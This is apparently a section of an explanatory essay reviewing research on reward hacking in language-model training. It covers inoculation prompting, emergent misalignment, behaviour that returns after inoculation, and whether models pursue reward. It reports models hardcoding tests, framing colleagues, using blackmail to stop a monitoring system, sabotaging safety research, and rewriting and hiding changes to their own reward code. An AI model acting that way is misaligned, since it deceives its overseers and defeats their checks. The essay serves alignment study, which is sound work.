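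The labels were perfect only for the final programs. This kind of training rewards the model for copying every word of an example, so the model was trained to reproduce the suspicious reasoning as much as the honest code. Whether the training feedback was bad therefore depends on whether the reasoning counts as part of what it approved. Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the programs alone, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the reasoning. A model can also pick up traits from another model's output through patterns no reader would notice, although this usually requires both to have been trained from the same starting model. The results for the other models make it unlikely that such patterns explain the whole effect.

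Turner, who supervised the project, counts the result as a success for his view of reward as a chisel, since what a model learned depended on the thoughts that led to an answer as well as on the answer. One reader objected that the experiment reinforced *written* thoughts. Training makes those words more likely through whatever change inside the network does so most easily, which may not be to strengthen the computation that originally produced them. The objection is fair, but the written thoughts still mattered enough to help predict whether the model will special-case.

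### Changing the instructions

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did nearly the reverse. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a small model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on programs that all hardcoded the answer to a test. One version of the training used ordinary programming requests as prompts. In the other, each prompt also asked for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs. They then gave both models ordinary requests and checked the resulting programs against the visible test and two hidden ones.

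The model that had seen requests for bad code wrote more correct programs and hardcoded less. With two of the four instructions the researchers tried, it did better than it had before training, although it had never seen an honest solution. It had probably learned to answer requests and write valid code without learning to hardcode when no one asked it to. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to write in C#, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

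Wichers and colleagues changed the instructions to match the flawed reward, rather than correcting the reward as is usual. If someone asks for a program that only has to pass the tests, a hardcoded program is a good answer.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found the same effect with a simpler example. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead included a sentence about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

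Their explanation is that the sentence makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. We can see this in the same simple model as the boat's choice. If the probability of answering in Spanish is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, each training example in Spanish raises the preference $z$ by

$$\Delta z=\alpha\,\frac{d}{dz}\ln p=\alpha(1-p)$$

Without a special instruction, $p$ might be 0.01, so a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives a step of 0.099. If the instruction raises $p$ to 0.95, the step is only 0.005, about a twentieth as large. The capitals still have low probability, so the model learns those.

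This predicts that the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behavior before training, the better it will work in training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two measures in four settings. But none of their instructions made the untrained Qwen model hardcode, and some still worked very well. Those instructions may have made hardcoding less surprising without making it common enough to observe, or the model may have learned to follow instructions early in training. Wording can also matter in ways that are hard to foresee. In an experiment on flattery, telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

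Tan and colleagues also kept the instruction the same and changed the model. They first trained a model to write in capitals when its name is Alice and in Spanish when its name is Bob. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation after this training but not before it. An engineer could not judge the effect of "You are Alice" from the training examples alone, because the sentence has no connection with capital letters until a model learns one.

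### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

Hardcoding is annoying in itself, but learning to do it can also affect a model's behavior more broadly. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks used in the company's real training. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, these models also cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehavior "emergent misalignment". When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the other misbehavior.

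Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, including how often the model resorted to blackmail or other misconduct to stop the installation of a monitoring system and how often it framed a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat under ordinary instructions became clearly more misaligned. Models trained with the added sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also learned to cheat, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated.

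The researchers then tried to produce the same effect with documents. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. One document retold the story of OpenAI's circling boat as the beginning of a successful safety method. After this training, the model approved of reward hacking in interviews and defended it in debates. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

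Documents can influence what a model learns later. In a further experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same coding tasks, the model cited consequences much more often when explaining its moral judgments. Neither the documents nor the coding tasks had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that it is easier to create a new association than to break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model picks up from ordinary text. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and one set of tasks, and far more documents might break the old association.

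Other attempts to repeat Anthropic's results have been less successful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes training experiments at the UK AI Security Institute on Olmo and GPT-OSS models, whose parameters are public. The models usually learned to cheat, but their other misbehavior varied widely. The researchers compared six sets of instructions on one Olmo model, including some that approved of cheating and some that condemned it, and found no clear benefit from approval. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of framing a colleague and obstructing a monitoring system.

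Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat on a wider range of tasks and found almost no broad misalignment. They then continued the training while instructing the models that cheating was profoundly unsafe and that they should never consider it. The models obeyed briefly, lost some reward and went back to cheating. This had no noticeable effect on their behavior elsewhere.

It is unclear why these results differ. Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behavior, so they aren't immune. Perhaps a model that learns many unrelated tricks is less likely to develop a general representation of itself as a cheat. A reader of their post also wrote that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and were never published. If so, the published results exaggerate how reliably it occurs.

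### Behavior that comes back

Inoculation can also leave misalignment that the usual checks don't detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for such answers. When they then tested it on unrelated questions with the same instruction present, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Training on a model's own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, so there is some reason to hope that the effect would be milder there, though not absent.

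Prompts that differ from the training instruction can also trigger the unwanted behavior. In another experiment, the same researchers trained models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. The models sometimes returned to an unwanted character when told *never* to adopt one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a method that uses an invented word as a warning label. On questions like those in training, misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine.

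*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts brought back more of the old behavior when they put the network into an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behavior better than similarity of wording did, although the evidence is only a correlation. So inoculation seems to make a behavior less likely by default without removing it. Such a model might suit a company whose customers never write anything like the training instructions, but another company's standard instructions might bring the behavior back.

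### What the reward leaves open

Several of these experiments keep the reward or the training answers the same and change something else.

| Source | Kept the same | Changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues | Honest answers | Whether the instruction to pass the tests stayed in | More special-casing without it than with it |
| Wichers and colleagues | Hardcoded answers | Whether the prompts asked for them | Less hardcoding later if they did |
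| Jose and Stastny | Coding tasks and reward | Whether the prompts allowed cheating | Much less broad misalignment if they did |
| Jose and Stastny | Coding tasks, reward and prompts | Documents linking cheating to a moral view | More moral judgments based on consequences |

If the same reward can produce either a model that frames its colleagues or one that behaves about as well as an honest model, the reward function alone doesn't determine whether training will give the designers what they want. A judgment about what training will produce has to be about the whole training setup, which includes the reward, the prompts, the starting model and anything else that affects the result.

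Someone who prefers to blame the objective can reply that the prompts are part of it, because the training objective is an average over situations and different prompts create different situations. Rewarding a hardcoded program is a mistake if the user asked for a correct program, but not if the user asked for the tests to be passed by any means. On this view, inoculation removes a mismatch by changing the situations in which the reward applies, much as adding beach photos would change the objective for the cow detector.

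This reply works for the second and third rows but not for the fourth, where the coding tasks, reward and prompts were all the same and only the starting model differed. The objective was therefore the same on any reasonable definition. The experiment with Alice has the same structure. *EleutherAI's Investigating reward hacking* gives another example, in which similar training affected two families of models differently. GPT-OSS models became better at finding loopholes they hadn't met in training whether or not they were asked to cheat, while Qwen models became better at this only when asked.

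The reward still matters. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their tests, the models neither learned to cheat nor became more misaligned. We can also tell before any training that a test which expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 rewards the wrong program. As with the pneumonia classifier, this judgment is about whether the reward matches what people value, which is a separate question from what training on it will do.

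### The cost of blaming the setup

The training setup includes everything the designers choose, so it is nearly always correct to blame a bad result on the setup, but often unhelpful. If "outer misalignment" means any fault in the setup, the term applies even to CoinRun, and few cases are left to call "inner misalignment".

Chance is one of the few influences on a model's behavior that can't easily be attributed to the training setup. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained the same Olmo model twice, with the same documents and tasks but different random choices. One version framed a colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%. Even so, a critic could say that the designers chose a setup with unpredictable results.

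In 2020, Hubinger avoided part of this problem by calling the whole process "aligned" or not, and using "outer" only for the objective and its environment. This usage seems better. An engineer can then say that a setup was misaligned because it produced a model that hardcodes, and separately that the tests rewarded hardcoding. If the tests were fine and the reasoning in the examples caused the problem, as in the experiment with honest answers, she can say that instead.

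Diagnosing a failure also involves identifying which change would have helped. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 found that their model could earn rewards by looking up finished repairs, so they used a second system, a "hack agent", to search the training environments for leaks. They closed the leaks it found and repeated the process until it could find no more. They could keep the same rule for giving rewards, because a program that passed the tests was now much more likely to contain a genuine repair. The earlier setup was misaligned, but the developers knew what to fix because they had found the specific problem, which was that the model could download the answer.

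### Do these models pursue reward?

As with the boat, we can judge the tests without knowing why a model games them, but the reason affects what the model will do in new situations.

Turner thinks that nearly all the cheating observed in language models is specification gaming and that his 2022 argument about reward still holds. His main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment that trained models on increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave them a chance to rewrite the code for their own reward. Turner says they did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic's summary gives 45 of 32,768, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those the model also hid what it had done. Even the higher rate is very low for a system that supposedly cares about reward above all.

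A model that rarely tampers with the code that computes its reward could still be pursuing reward, by working out what the grader will approve and writing that. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying the way people write about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

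He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. Language models are trained on many stories in which clever AI systems crave reward, and may come to behave like those characters. Giving a model a chosen priority also seems easier than he expected, so someone could make it seek reward just by telling it to. Finally, he has withdrawn an earlier argument that a system could not learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. A language model already knows this when reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

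Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself, and has set out two predictions that could prove him wrong:

- The first fails if someone publishes a credible case of a model that chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in varied situations. The model must have learned this from standard training, without instructions or examples that told it to maximize reward, and it must try to influence the reward signal itself.
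- The second fails if, in addition, there is good evidence that the behavior doesn't come from stories about AI. For example, it might also appear in a model that had never read about AI.

These are usefully specific, but Turner could win the first even if some models are reward optimizers by his own definition. A model that always wrote what it expected the grader to like, and never tampered with anything, could fit that definition without counting against him.

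Gwern Branwen disagrees with Turner, arguing that reward *is* the target for language models and that this is why models such as Claude cheat on tests. Gwern adds that Turner's argument covers only a narrow and mostly obsolete class of systems. But we would also expect cheating from a model that had learned to make tests pass rather than to seek reward, since the tests and the reward always went together in training, like the targets and the points in the boat's lagoon. Gwern's earlier point that a network can learn to track reward shows that a language model could do so, but not whether a particular one does.

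Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explain in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* why training alone may not determine which motive a model ends up with. A motive spreads if it leads to behavior that causes training to strengthen it. Several motives that lead to the same hardcoded program can therefore all spread, and the outcome depends partly on which motive the model was already inclined towards. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that a capable system may also reflect on its motives and change them, an important influence that the behavioral selection model leaves out.

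The experiment with honest answers also suggests that a habit can grow during training even if it earns no reward. The researchers kept only honest programs, so thoughts about passing tests did not help an answer get into the training data. Those thoughts spread because they happened to accompany answers that the researchers kept. A list of the motives that earn the most reward would leave out such a habit.

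Yudelson and Ivanov have some of the most direct evidence of reward-seeking. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and both of their models sought reward more than before in several tests for this behavior. But the increase was large mainly in coding tasks or where the scoring rule was obvious. In a maze task, models could find and exploit the file that computed their reward. They rarely looked, but they exploited the file when they did. A general desire for reward should have produced more even results, so the researchers think the models had learned a collection of tricks and a slight preference for using them. They also acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced a more consistent reward-seeker.

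OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research found a different pattern in a model late in reinforcement learning for general abilities. In some situations, the model reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and what the test rewarded, which the researchers call "metagaming". This reasoning could be wrong. For example, in a test of whether it would refuse dangerous instructions, a model might recognize that its alignment was being tested but still conclude that the test rewarded obedience. The researchers rarely saw successful reward hacking during this training and found no sign of the villainous character that some emergently misaligned models adopt.

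Such mistakes are informative because a fixed habit of hardcoding wouldn't depend on what the model believes about its grader. Researchers could give a model the same visible tests twice, once telling it convincingly that those tests decide its grade and once that hidden tests do. If it hardcodes only in the first case, its behavior follows the grade it expects. It might still seek the grade for some other purpose, and a model that suspects an experiment may not believe either statement. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that such reasoning makes behavior harder to interpret, but add that researchers can still study it directly in current models.
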